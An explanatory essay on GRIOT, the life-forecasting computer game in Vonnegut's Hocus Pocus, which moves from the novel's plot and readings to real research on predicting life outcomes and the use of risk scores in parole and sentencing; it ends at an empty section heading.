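# GRIOT, the life-prediction program in Kurt Vonnegut's Hocus Pocus

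## What GRIOT is and what happens to it in the novel

GRIOT is a fictional computer game in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Hocus Pocus* (1990), which Publishers Weekly called a "scathing social/political/philosophical satire". A player types in a few facts about a person, such as age, race and education, and the program makes up a life story for that person based on what has happened to real people of the same description. The narrator describes the game mainly in a digression of a few pages at the end of chapter 12, and mentions it again in chapters 18 and 24.

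### The story around the game

The narrator is Eugene Debs Hartke, a Vietnam veteran who is writing in a prison library in 2001 while he waits for his trial. He trained at West Point, rose to lieutenant colonel, and spent his last year in Vietnam presenting the war to reporters and newly landed troops, work that he now regards as lying. In 1975 he left Saigon on the last American helicopter. Sam Wakefield, a general who had turned against the war and become president of Tarkington College in upstate New York, hired him to teach physics there. Tarkington has about 300 students, most of them rich, whose learning difficulties keep them out of other colleges. Hartke stayed until 1991, when the trustees fired him over his love affairs and over remarks that a student had secretly taped. He then taught prisoners across the lake at Athena, a maximum-security prison that holds only Black men and that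 a Japanese company runs for profit.

Athena had 10,000 inmates by the end, with six men in each cell meant for two, and Hartke estimates that thirty of them died each year for every student who graduated from Tarkington. On a winter night two years before he writes, an armed gang blew open the prison gate to free one drug boss and drove off with him, leaving everyone else free to walk out. Most of the prisoners stayed or soon turned back. The rest crossed the frozen lake, occupied the college and took its trustees hostage, and many people died. The state then turned the campus into a prison. Hartke was its warden for a time, then became an inmate, charged with planning the escape. He says the hostages thought he had planned it because they did not believe that Black men could plan anything.

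### The game and its name

GRIOT uses statistical prediction, forecasting what will happen to one person from records of what happened to similar people. The base rate of an outcome is the share of a group that experiences it. If 30 of every 100 men of a certain description go to prison, their base rate of prison is 30 percent. The novel's version is a toy, but researchers and public authorities have built real programs that forecast lives this way.

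In West Africa a griot is a storyteller, musician and praise singer, usually by inheritance, who memorizes and performs the history of a community and the genealogies of its families. Hartke introduces the computer game in chapter 12 and returns to it later, but he does not explain its name. Both the singer and the program recount lives, but the program puts together a life for the player from what happened to strangers instead of reciting what the player's own forebears did.

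GRIOT is a computer game made by Parker Brothers, in real life the American firm that sold Monopoly. Hartke writes its name in capitals with a trademark sign. The college's only copy is in the Pahlavi Pavilion, a new recreation centre with pool, ping-pong and a bowling alley in the basement, and it is the most popular computer game there. People try it on themselves or on anyone they care to imagine. Although the novel is full of prisons, no judge, warden or employer uses GRIOT in chapter 12, and its stories do not affect anyone's prison sentence or job.

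GRIOT's makers boast that no copy on the market is more than three months old, and that their programmers keep adding information on how life is going for plumbers, podiatrists, Vietnamese refugees, drug dealers, paralysed people and every other kind of person in the continental United States and Canada. A copy kept in a recreation centre for some years after its sale would presumably be out of date, but Hartke does not mention how old the college's copy was.

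By 2001 Hartke has a further reason to doubt GRIOT. A Korean company has bought Parker Brothers and is moving all production to Indonesia, where labour costs next to nothing. The new owners promise to keep up with American lives by satellite, but Hartke does not believe them. This doubt applies to the new copies, though, and he played the game in his teaching years, when the old firm still made it.

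### What a player enters and what comes back

A profile is the set of facts a player enters about a person. Hartke says it includes age, race, level of education, present situation, drug use and other details. The person can be real, such as a neighbour, or made up, and the program handles both in the same way. Hartke remarks that the machine does not care about anything, least of all whether it hurts people's feelings.

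GRIOT requires some entries. If the player leaves out race, the program displays a prompt for ethnic origin and does not continue until the player answers, so the player cannot see what GRIOT would predict for someone of unspecified race. The same happens if education is missing. Hartke gives these two as examples, so there may be other required entries.

Once the profile is complete, the program produces a biography, and the same profile never gives the same biography twice. Hartke compares this to life, which also holds many possibilities, and explains that the stories follow the odds of winning and losing. The novel gives no further technical detail, but an example with invented figures shows the implication. Suppose that 60 of every 100 men with a certain profile go to prison. A program that always gave the most likely outcome would predict prison for all of them. A program that follows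 the odds would predict prison in about 60 of 100 runs and some other life in the rest, so a player would have to run the same profile many times to learn the odds.

### Hartke's two runs

Hartke brings up GRIOT when recounting the day of his dismissal. While crossing the campus to meet the trustees, he passes Marilyn Shaw, a colleague who had been a nurse in Vietnam. Wakefield had hired them both, and Hartke believes that Wakefield saved their lives. Some years earlier, Hartke had used GRIOT to try to find out what would have become of him without Wakefield, rather than to predict his future. He left the Tarkington job out of his profile and entered only his life up to the end of the war, so that the program would work out how the following years might have gone without Wakefield's offer.

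GRIOT had records of the Vietnam War and the kinds of veterans it had produced, and from these it described Hartke as a burned-out alcoholic who beats his wife and ends up on Skid Row. Hartke supposes this was because he served in Vietnam for so long, but he is guessing, since nothing in the passage suggests that the program gives reasons for its stories.

He ran the profile again and did a little better. This time he stayed in the army and became an instructor at West Point, but he was bored and unhappy. He again lost his wife and drank, a series of girlfriends soon had enough of him and his depressions, and he again died of cirrhosis of the liver. One would expect the repeated outcomes if they were common among veterans like him, but two runs are far too few to establish that.

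GRIOT's West Point story is closer to being right than Hartke lets on, because it is roughly the life he was planning before he ran into Wakefield in 1975. Chapter 20 goes back to that year, when Hartke had just come home from the war. He planned to take a master's degree in physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and return to West Point as a teacher, still in uniform. He went to Cambridge for the entrance examination but could answer only about a quarter of the questions. Afterwards, in a Chinese restaurant, he lost his temper and punched a stranger. He ran out and met Wakefield, who calmed the staff, paid for the damage and offered him the job at Tarkington.

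Other parts of the forecast were partly right. Hartke did lose his wife, in a sense, to a madness that ran in her family, but he learned of it only after the war, so it was not in the profile he had entered. He did have a long series of affairs. The program was wrong about drink, at least by his own account that he has always been moderate, and the disease he has in 2001 is tuberculosis. He judged the West Point story worse than his real life at the time, when he was a professor with a house and a secure post. He writes down the comparison as a prisoner awaiting trial, which neither story had predicted.

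If Hartke still had the game, he would enter Marilyn Shaw's life and leave Wakefield out of it. He admits that he has no idea how much the old version contained about nurses who had served in Vietnam. Any program of this kind can only be as good as its records of people like the person in question. GRIOT evidently had plenty of records on soldiers but may have had few on army nurses. Hartke could not have told, because a story based on a handful of cases might read as smoothly as one based on thousands. He adds that he needs no program to know that Shaw's war was harsher than his. Every soldier she dealt with was wounded, and all of them wanted her to make them whole again.

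### The convicts' runs

During the occupation of the college, Hartke showed the escaped prisoners how the game worked. One after another they entered their race, age, schooling, preferred drugs and what they knew of their family background. In the lives the program generated for them, they almost always went straight to prison for long terms, and any who were paroled were soon back behind bars. The program had used odds in the same way to generate lives for Hartke, but his included both Skid Row and West Point, while the convicts' hardly varied.

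If Hartke's account is right, the stories could all have ended in prison because nearly everyone in the records who resembled these men had gone there, or because the men had told the program they were prisoners. If only 60 percent of similar people in the records had gone to prison, ten runs in a row would all end there less than once in a hundred attempts. At 95 percent, it would happen about six times in ten. The passage doesn't settle which explanation is right. Hartke includes present situation in his general list of entries but not in his list of what the convicts typed in, though that second list trails off. If they did enter that they were prisoners, a story about prison was hardly a forecast; otherwise, the program predicted prison from race, family, schooling and drugs.

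In either case, the match between the stories and the men's lives is weak evidence that GRIOT was accurate, because everyone who tried it that day was already a convict. A crude program that predicted prison for every badly schooled Black man would have matched their lives just as well, and nobody in the scene runs the profiles of similar men who had stayed free.

Hartke also reports how GRIOT's results changed with race. A Hispanic prisoner fared no better than a Black one. A white prisoner's outlook was somewhat brighter if he could read and write, had never been in a mental hospital and had never been dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. If he failed any of these conditions, he got the same future as a Black or Hispanic prisoner. Hartke mentions no conditions that would improve the outlook for Black or Hispanic prisoners. The results for Asian and Native American prisoners were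 unpredictable. Hartke does not mention who ran these trials. Athena's inmates were all Black, because the novel's Supreme Court had ordered prisoners to be separated by race, so whoever ran the trials must have entered other people or invented them.

The convicts hated the machine and smashed it. Hartke does not blame them, and he regrets letting them know it was there. It was the only copy of GRIOT in the Pavilion, so he cannot look up Marilyn Shaw in 2001, although he is locked up on the same campus. The novel's account of GRIOT's stories therefore depends entirely on Hartke's memory. He admits in chapter 4 that elaborate lying used to come easily to him, but maintains that he has given it up.

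After that, GRIOT appears in the book as a figure of speech. Chapter 18 concerns a private detective who had posed as a college gardener to collect evidence of Hartke's affairs. The detective had told Hartke that his wife fell in love with a school dietician and disappeared with her and the three children. Hartke now thinks the story may have been true or GRIOT could have made it up, and he does not much care which. In chapter 24 he remembers lying in bed with Zuzu Johnson, the wife of Wakefield's successor as college president, and planning an escape to Venice. She would open a flower shop there and photograph tourists in gondolas, and he would teach English. He writes that the two of them were far better than GRIOT at inventing futures. For him the plans were part of the lovemaking, but Zuzu had taken them seriously and was ready to leave.

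## Three ways to read GRIOT

Hartke reports what GRIOT did and how the convicts reacted, but he draws no lesson from it, and some of the writing on the novel barely mentions the game. Splice Today's *Thrilling Lies* (2026), which finds the book almost eerily accurate about the future, gives GRIOT half a sentence, calling it a "proto-AI" that produces "statistically-averaged hypothetical lives". That description is slightly inaccurate, because an average would be the same on every run and GRIOT never gives the same biography twice. The essay spends more time on whether Hartke is an honest narrator. The Avocado's *A Series of Accidents #17* discusses the novel's prison and revolt at some length but does not mention the game. Neither essay interprets GRIOT's role in the book, but the text allows at least three readings.

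### A mirror of the country

On the simplest reading, GRIOT is accurate and the fault lies with the country it describes. In the novel's America, poor Black men go to prison in great numbers, and GRIOT's stories repeat what is in its records. On this view, the convicts had every reason to be angry, but at the country rather than the game.

The order of chapter 12 supports this. Hartke reports how the stories changed with race, ending with the unpredictable results for Asian and Native American prisoners, and then turns at once to a Supreme Court ruling. The Court had found it cruel and inhumane to confine people where another race outnumbers their own, so it ordered prisoners separated by race. Many jurisdictions had too few Asian or Native American convicts for separate prisons to be economical. Hawaii had two Native American prisoners, and Wyoming had one Asian prisoner. The Court said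 such places should treat these prisoners as honorary Whites. New York had plenty of both groups and gave each its own prison, one at Niagara Falls and the other on Long Island.

The ruling makes a prisoner's race depend partly on a prison budget, since the same man could be White in Wyoming and Asian in New York. GRIOT will not run until the player enters a race, and its records come from a country that assigns a man's race in this way and then uses it to decide where he lives. "Honorary White" was also a real status, which apartheid South Africa gave to Japanese businessmen.

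In chapter 8, Hartke describes an old letter to the college's magazine from a Mrs de Wet, a Tarkington graduate of the 1920s whose husband owned a gold mine in South Africa. He thinks she probably left college writing no better than most of the prisoners across the lake. His grandfather, a socialist gardener, would have taken her address as proof that she lived off underpaid Black miners. He would have seen the growing prison at Athena as a trick to keep the leaders of the poor out of the class struggle and make everyone else accept whatever terms employers offered. Hartke thinks this view of the prison was probably out of date, because investors no longer had any use for poor and weak people, however docile, now that machines did their work without complaint. He suggests that the sign on the prison gate should say it was a pity the men had been born, since they were good for nothing.

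That remark returns to a theme of Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), which describes an America whose managers and engineers learned during a war to run production with almost no workers. In the city of Ilium, they live on one side of a river with the machines, nearly everyone else lives on the other, and few people have any reason to cross. The state puts the people it no longer needs into the army or public works crews. In *Hocus Pocus*, a great many of them are in prison, and a lake divides the two populations. Before Hartke went to work at Athena, he had seen only three prisoners in the valley, and only because their truck had broken down. Most people in the town had never seen one.

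EBSCO's *Hocus Pocus by Kurt Vonnegut*, a reference summary, also stresses the contrast between a college for the rich and a prison for poor minorities. The novel strengthens this contrast by giving people in both places the same gifts and failings. Lowell Chung, a student whose mother owned half of Honolulu, could not read, write or do mathematics. He received his degree in 1984 and won an Olympic bronze medal for riding four years later. His girlfriend, Claudia Roosevelt, could multiply and divide large numbers in her head but was hopeless at everything else. Alton Darwin, a 25-year-old Black prisoner serving life without parole, could do the same sort of arithmetic and spoke with great intelligence. Family money protected the two students from the consequences of their failings. Hartke does not mention money among GRIOT's entries, though his list is incomplete.

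Chapter 9 makes it difficult to blame the country for everything. In the drug trade, Darwin had killed rivals, informers, bystanders and people he mistook for someone else, and he never showed remorse. Hartke writes that many of the other convicts were homicidal maniacs and that nobody is sorrier than he is that they tasted freedom. The Avocado observes that the novel presents the inmates only as more honest and less successful in their cruelty than the world outside, not as saintly victims. Hartke includes himself in that world, saying that he killed far more people than Darwin did but had the full cooperation of his government. The mirror reading therefore explains well whom the country punishes, but it does not show that the men in Athena had done nothing to deserve punishment.

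The characters also can't be sure that GRIOT is connected to the country at all. Its new owners promise to keep the records current by satellite, and one chapter later Hartke describes another company that boasted about its satellites, Microsecond Arbitrage. It claimed that its computers were linked to markets all over the world. They would buy up bargains in food, housing, fuel and medicine before the people who needed these things knew about them, then make those people bid against one another, and the company's investors would profit. But the computers were connected only to each other and to the customers. Robert Moellenkamp, the chairman of Tarkington's trustees, was elated as his printer turned out descriptions of brilliant deals in Tierra del Fuego and Uganda. He was already as poor as any convict in Athena but didn't know it, and while elated he agreed to dismiss Hartke.

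Vonnegut gives no hint that the old GRIOT was a fraud of this kind, and its stories did resemble the convicts' lives. But Hartke was no better able to check the records behind a biography than Moellenkamp was to check a trade in Uganda.

### A wrong done by the program

Even if GRIOT's records were sound, one could object to how it uses them. It treats a person as an example of a type and shows him the result, and it cannot care how he takes it. By contrast, a military computer in one of Vonnegut's early short stories destroys itself because it is not human and cannot love. Hartke regrets having shown GRIOT to the convicts, which would be odd if he thought the game had simply taught them something useful about their country.

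*Player Piano* contains a more serious version of the same wrong. In that novel, machines hold every citizen's test scores, which determine what work a person may do. Bud Calhoun, an engineer, invents a device that does his own job and so puts himself out of work. His invention proves that design would suit him, but he loses the chance of a career in it because the machines go by his tests, which show no aptitude for design. The players of GRIOT lose nothing of that kind, because nobody acts on its stories, so any wrong it does them must come from telling those stories.

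Hartke's earlier dealings with the prisoners suggest what that might be. The prison deliberately kept them from knowing where they were. They arrived in windowless steel boxes on the backs of trucks, and their televisions played only recordings at least ten years old, so that no unsettled question from outside could worry them. Hartke broke the rule by telling Darwin and other men serving life about the forest, the lake and the small college whose bells they could hear, because he thought they had a right to know. This enriched their dreams of escape, and he asks whether such dreams are what people elsewhere call the virtue of hope. He had similarly helped dying soldiers in Vietnam to imagine that they would soon be well and at home.

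GRIOT had the opposite effect. Men who had just walked out of prison sat down to play, and almost every story sent them back.

The stories also left out most of what made these men individuals. On the second day after the escape, Darwin put on ice skates for the first time and found he could skate because he already knew how to roller-skate. He had declared himself president of a new country and planned to sell the forest's timber to the Japanese and reopen the town's factories. An hour or so after explaining this to Hartke, he was back on the rink, where a bullet killed him. Hartke regards the plans as delusions of grandeur, but they are not what one would expect from a profile of race, age, schooling and drugs.

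Darwin's family history shows another way a type can mislead. After the First World War, when all the pilots coming home were white, his great-grandfather appeared at country fairs strapped into the front cockpit of an aeroplane. A white pilot crouched out of sight behind him and did the flying, and people travelled long distances to see a Black man fly. A program working from the records of those years would have given a Black man almost no chance of becoming a pilot. The odds would have been correct, but they would have been no guide to whether he could learn to fly, because the armed forces did not train Black pilots.

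It is hard to blame GRIOT, because the convicts hardly needed it to predict what would happen to them. When the gate came down, most of them stayed or turned back because they concluded, correctly in Hartke's opinion, that the authorities would shoot them on sight. They were Black, and in that valley their skin marked them as convicts. People with guns had already reduced them to a type, and smashing a computer did not change that. GRIOT's insistence on race even had some value, because a player could change only that entry and see what difference it made. This is how Hartke knows that race affected the stories.

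The remaining complaint is that these particular men, in their first days out of prison, did not need to see such stories. Hartke seems aware that he was the one who showed them the game.

### A game about luck

Chapter 12 is also about Sam Wakefield, perhaps more than it is about computers. The digression on GRIOT starts when Hartke passes Marilyn Shaw, and the chapter ends with her repeating the first words Wakefield ever said to him, "What's the hurry, son?", which are also the novel's subtitle. In between, Hartke uses GRIOT to work out what one job offer had been worth to him.

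Little in Hartke's record suggested he would get that offer. He was 35, had no idea what to do with the rest of his life, and held only a bachelor's degree from West Point. Tarkington also needed someone to play its bells, which worked from a keyboard like a piano's, and Hartke had once wanted to be a jazz pianist. He calls this the largest helping of manna from heaven he ever received. He says the happiest moments of his life were spent ringing those bells at the start and end of each day.

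His bad luck was just as hard to foresee. The University of Michigan had accepted him, and he was planning to become a journalist, when he was unexpectedly offered a place at West Point and his father pushed him into taking it. The Avocado traces this to a science fair, where Hartke cheated at his father's urging and was thrown out, and where a military recruiter then took an interest in him. The recruiter was Wakefield, who also rescued Hartke after the war.

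Shaw's story has the same mixture. Wakefield found her after the war in a computer science course at New York University. She no longer wanted to be a nurse, and when he suggested teaching, she asked whether the town had a branch of Alcoholics Anonymous. After Wakefield killed himself, she disappeared for a week, and Hartke found her drunk and asleep on a pool table in a local café. As far as he knows, she never got drunk again, and she rose to head the science department. She was later killed by a bullet, which Hartke assumes was a stray because he cannot think who would have wanted to murder her. Hartke thinks the job saved her life, but it also brought her to the valley where she died. Without Wakefield, she might have lived longer but had a worse life. Hartke's own job there similarly led him to prison, which neither of his GRIOT runs predicted.

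This is the most convincing of the three readings as an account of Hartke and Shaw. It explains why Hartke went to the game and why its errors about him matter. It explains the convicts less well, because some of them had been through the same war as Hartke and Shaw, but no former general had sought them out to offer them a job. Hartke writes in chapter 11 that none of the trustees who dismissed him had fought in Vietnam or would have let a son go, but that many sons of unknown families in the town and in the prison across the lake had been sent to the war.

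This kind of luck depends on personal connections. Wakefield helped a fellow officer and a nurse he had known in Vietnam. GRIOT could not have predicted that he would meet Hartke on a particular day in 1975, but its records would include any similar rescues of other veterans, and its odds would reflect how common they were. If the convicts' stories almost always led to prison, one possible reason is that men like them rarely received such offers.

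## How well a life can be predicted from facts about a person

By the time *Hocus Pocus* came out in 1990, several million Americans had filled in a health risk appraisal, a questionnaire that a computer used to estimate their chance of dying within ten years. Russell (1987), in *Living Can Be Hazardous To Your Health*, traces the method to a 1970 book by the Indianapolis physician Lewis Robbins and his colleague Jack Hall. Robbins and Hall used death certificates and the census to find the average ten-year risk of death for people of the patient's age, sex and race, then adjusted it for the patient's habits and health. The federal Centers for Disease Control began distributing a computer version in the late 1970s, and private firms followed.

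The Carter Center in Atlanta presented a new appraisal to health professionals in the autumn of 1987. Its 45 questions produced a "risk age", which was 56 for Jimmy Carter, then 63. In one of the center's invented examples, a 55-year-old man had a risk age of 69.5 and a more than 50 percent chance of dying of a heart attack within ten years, compared with an average of 5 percent. Even for this man, who had no good habits, the forecast was close to a coin toss. On the form, the developers described the appraisal as an "educational tool".

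*Life Expectancy* (Anderson, 2024) reproduces the code of a cruder program, written in the 1980s for the Timex Sinclair 1000 home computer, that prints an estimated age at death. It starts from 71, raises this to 76 for married users, subtracts 5 years for smoking and up to 10 for drinking, and adds 7 for women. It does not take race into account. It also subtracts 3 years for anyone who has been well off for most of their life, though Anderson thinks it was meant to add them. The program can even give an age at death that the user has already passed. For an unmarried man of 69 who smokes, drinks heavily, never exercises and is often tense and ill, but has no excess weight and was never well off, the estimate is 51.5.

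These programs dealt only with death and health, whereas GRIOT also covers marriage, work and prison.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 hundreds of researchers entered the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to forecast outcomes closer to those GRIOT predicts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The contest used data from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000, many of them with unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. They also tested the children, visited their homes and, in the later rounds, questioned teachers and the children themselves. The contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

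The teams had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit, material hardship in the household, eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families so that the teams could build their models, and kept the rest for scoring. This made the task easier than a true forecast, because the teams could learn from families who had already reached the same year.

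The score was R², the share of variation that a forecast explains:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast ÷ squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average for every family scores 0. The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They all tended to miss the same families, usually those far from the average, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades.

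The organisers also built a simple model with four predictors. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. GRIOT also requires two of the facts a sociologist chose for this model, race and education, but for the person rather than the mother. The published scores are for all four predictors together, so they do not show how much race or education contributed.

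Because the six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes were mostly slow to change or physical, such as height, weight and whether the child's parents were married to each other. Household income was also relatively predictable, with an R² of 0.53. The median gain in R² over a model with a single predictor was 0.01.

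### Right about the group, unsure about the member

The facts about a person can matter even when R² is low. About 6 percent of the Challenge's training families had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper on how to score such forecasts. At that rate, 60 of 1,000 families would face eviction. Suppose a program divides the 1,000 into two equal groups and forecasts a risk of 10 percent for one and 2 percent for the other. Suppose also that it is exactly right, so 50 families in the first group and 10 in the second face eviction.

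The program finds a fivefold difference between the groups, which would be useful to a city deciding where to send help. But 450 of the 500 high-risk families keep their homes, and the program cannot distinguish them from the 50 that do not. Predicting 6 percent for everyone gives a total squared error of 56.4, and the program reduces this only to 54.8. Its R² is about 0.03, the same as the median in the 2026 study.

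GRIOT could therefore describe the country accurately, as it does on the first reading, and still predict one player's life poorly, unless nearly everyone in a group shares the same outcome. For example, if 95 of every 100 men with a certain profile went to prison, a forecast of prison would be right for 95 percent of them.

GRIOT also loses some accuracy because it picks outcomes at random, in proportion to their odds. If 60 of 100 similar men go to prison, always predicting prison is right for 60 of them, while predicting it for a random 60 percent is right for only 52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

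### life2vec and the Danish registers

The Challenge used a survey of a few thousand families. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) argued that far more detailed records would give different results. Their model, life2vec, uses Danish registers of work, income, residence and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015. It treats each event as a sentence in an artificial language and each life as a sequence of sentences, and learns from these sequences much as a language model learns from text. The researchers then trained it to predict who would die in the four years from January 2016. They also had it predict people's answers to personality questions, with less success.

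Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reports that life2vec's death forecasts are more than 78 percent accurate. That is less impressive than it sounds, because Savcisens and colleagues describe a random split of the population, and almost everyone in a random group of middle-aged Danes survives another four years. If 2 in 100 die, a program that predicts survival for everyone is right 98 percent of the time. The magazine says life2vec did significantly better than that guess, so the 78 percent presumably comes from a measure or a sample that gives deaths much more weight than they have in the population.

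If life2vec correctly classifies 78 percent of those who die and 78 percent of those who live, then among 10,000 people with 200 deaths, it would correctly predict 156 deaths and wrongly predict 2,156. Only about 7 in 100 of the people it predicted to die would do so. That is more than three times the base rate, which makes the prediction useful for research. On the researchers' preferred measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, about 11 percent better than the best rival method.

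Some of the deaths that life2vec failed to predict show what information the registers lack. The researchers looked at five people who died although the model had placed them at low risk. Two had accidents, two had cancers and one had a heart attack. The model did better for people with more health events on record. It also left out anyone with fewer than 12 income records in 2015, which probably excluded many people with irregular lives. In a column in the Taipei Times, F. D. Flam quotes the Harvard researcher Andrew Beam as saying that the system cannot predict whether someone will die in 10, 15 or 20 years. GRIOT's biographies, by contrast, continue until the person's death.

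### More people, and written lives

A later Dutch contest tested more strictly whether large registers help. In it, as Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Births are difficult to predict…*, 147 researchers predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, while others used registers covering about 6 million. The organisers scored the entries by F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who have a child. A perfect score is 1.

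The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the score, but the survey model still scored higher when the organisers compared the two on the same people. The register model identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, and only 55 percent of those it predicted would have a child did so. A version of life2vec and a large language model both scored 0.57, slightly below an older method that combines many decision trees.

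The survey's advantage came largely from one question, which asked whether people intended to have a child and when. A model using only the answer to that question scored 0.64. Hartke does not mention any such intention among GRIOT's entries.

The language model in the Dutch contest read life histories that researchers had converted from register entries into ordinary prose. *The Book of Life approach* (2025), by Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, describes this method. The method makes real forecasting more like GRIOT, since a program that can read a written life can also continue one. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the next event in a person's life, and their age when it happens, from their history up to that point. The model got both right 35.3 percent of the time, more than twice the rate of the next-best model. It was least accurate for people between the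 ages of 20 and 30, when many things happen at once.

Predicting a whole biography is much harder than predicting one event. If the model were equally accurate at every step and its errors were independent, it would predict five events in a row correctly about once in 180 attempts. A program with this accuracy could write thousands of believable lives and almost never produce the one the person actually lived.

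Other researchers give a language model only a demographic profile and ask it to answer as that person would. Argyle and colleagues did this in *Out of One, Many* (2023), using GPT-3 and the backgrounds of real American survey respondents, and its answers reproduced many patterns in the groups' opinions. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson got less encouraging results in a 2025 paper that compared four models with 3,200 people. When a model was asked to answer as a member of a group, its answers often resembled what outsiders thought of the group more than what members said, and they varied less than the members' did. The researchers attribute both problems to training that rewards the most likely wording. The models tested are now several generations old, and the tests covered opinions and experiences, not the course of a life.

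The finding does suggest another explanation for the convicts' stories. A program that understated the differences within groups in this way would predict prison for nearly every poor Black man, even if the real men in its records had led more varied lives. Hartke says that GRIOT follows the odds, which should prevent this, but he could not check.

### Where the limit comes from

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the Challenge's families to find out why its predictions were so poor. They divide a forecast's error into learning error and irreducible error. Suppose that children with identical records earn an average grade of 3.0, a program predicts 2.8, and one of the children gets 2.0. The gap of 0.2 between the prediction and the group's average is learning error, which a better method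 could remove. The gap of 1.0 between the child's grade and that average is irreducible error, because nothing in the records separates this child from the others. Over many children, the average squares of the two gaps add up to the forecast's average squared error.

The interviews showed how children with similar records can end up with different outcomes. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood until her father died and her mother became depressed. She then struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles, who went to school online, moved from the dining room to the basement for one term and played video games. His grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered when his mother ordered him back upstairs. The death of Bella's father and Charles's move both happened after age 9, when the last of the predictors was recorded. Lola did better than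 predicted, with an average of 3.75 instead of 3.04. When she was small, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which the survey could have recorded but didn't.

Richer data could capture more neighbours. But as Lundberg and colleagues point out, "more data" can mean more people, more facts about each person, or both. Records on more people reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each person reduce irreducible error, but they also make patterns harder to learn, because fewer people share each combination of facts. Even if all 12,942 variables in the Challenge were yes-or-no questions, the possible combinations would far outnumber all the people who have ever lived. Adding both people and facts can lower or raise the total error, depending on whether there are enough extra people for the program to learn how the extra facts relate to outcomes.

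In the Dutch study, training the register model on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved its predictions, but combining the two data sources raised the score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available. Sivak and colleagues simulated luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and estimated that this alone would limit even a fully informed model to a score between 0.86 and 0.96. The best entries scored well below that, so there is room for better data and methods. Cantrell and colleagues likewise note that they did not try several newer kinds of model. But the simulated limit is probably too high, because it leaves out luck in finding a partner, keeping a job or staying healthy.

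Lundberg and colleagues expect forecasts to be better over very short periods and when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value. The past may have been a good guide in the convicts' runs, if the men told GRIOT that they were already prisoners, but it was not in Hartke's. He met Wakefield after the point where his profile stopped, so the meeting was as unpredictable as the death of Bella's father.

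## Whether people should be judged by such predictions

GRIOT decides nothing in the novel, but real courts, parole boards and prisons act on forecasts. These usually take the form of a risk score, a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of some outcome, such as a new arrest. Accurate odds for people like a certain prisoner do not settle whether he should stay locked up because of them.

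### Programs against experts

A parole board without a program still has to guess what a prisoner will do. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to improve these guesses in Illinois. He chose 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

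*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares Burgess's results with those of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would violate parole, one was right 30 percent of the time and the other 51 percent, the same as Burgess's method. When they predicted success, the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, and Burgess's method 86 percent. The psychiatrists could also answer that they were uncertain, while Burgess's method classified everyone.

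The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this comparison and about a dozen like it in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and found that statistical rules were seldom worse than experts and often much better. Later reviews agree. In a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, the rules led by at least five percentage points in 46 percent of them, the experts led by that much in fewer than 6 percent, and the two did about equally well in the remaining 48 percent. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) cites research from more than 30 countries in which structured tools predicted violent reoffending better than clinical judgment alone.

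Recht thinks the rules win almost by definition. If a program must give everyone with the same profile the same forecast, and judges mark the forecasts by their average squared error, the expected error for a group with base rate q is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

where p is the forecast. This is smallest when p equals q, so the best possible forecast is the base rate itself. Experts can beat it only by noticing something that the profile omits. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that a human would spot the leg and a table would not. His reply was that someone should then count how often the experts' exceptions turn out to be right.

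Defenders of risk scores also value consistency. Setchi and colleagues, who work for the British justice ministry, write that scores reduce the effect of individual officers' biases. Burgess wanted a more liberal and less political parole system. A prisoner could also check which of Burgess's 21 points had counted against him, whereas an expert often cannot explain an intuition. That advantage disappears if the formula is secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its formula private. But it ruled that the scores must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

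### What other people did

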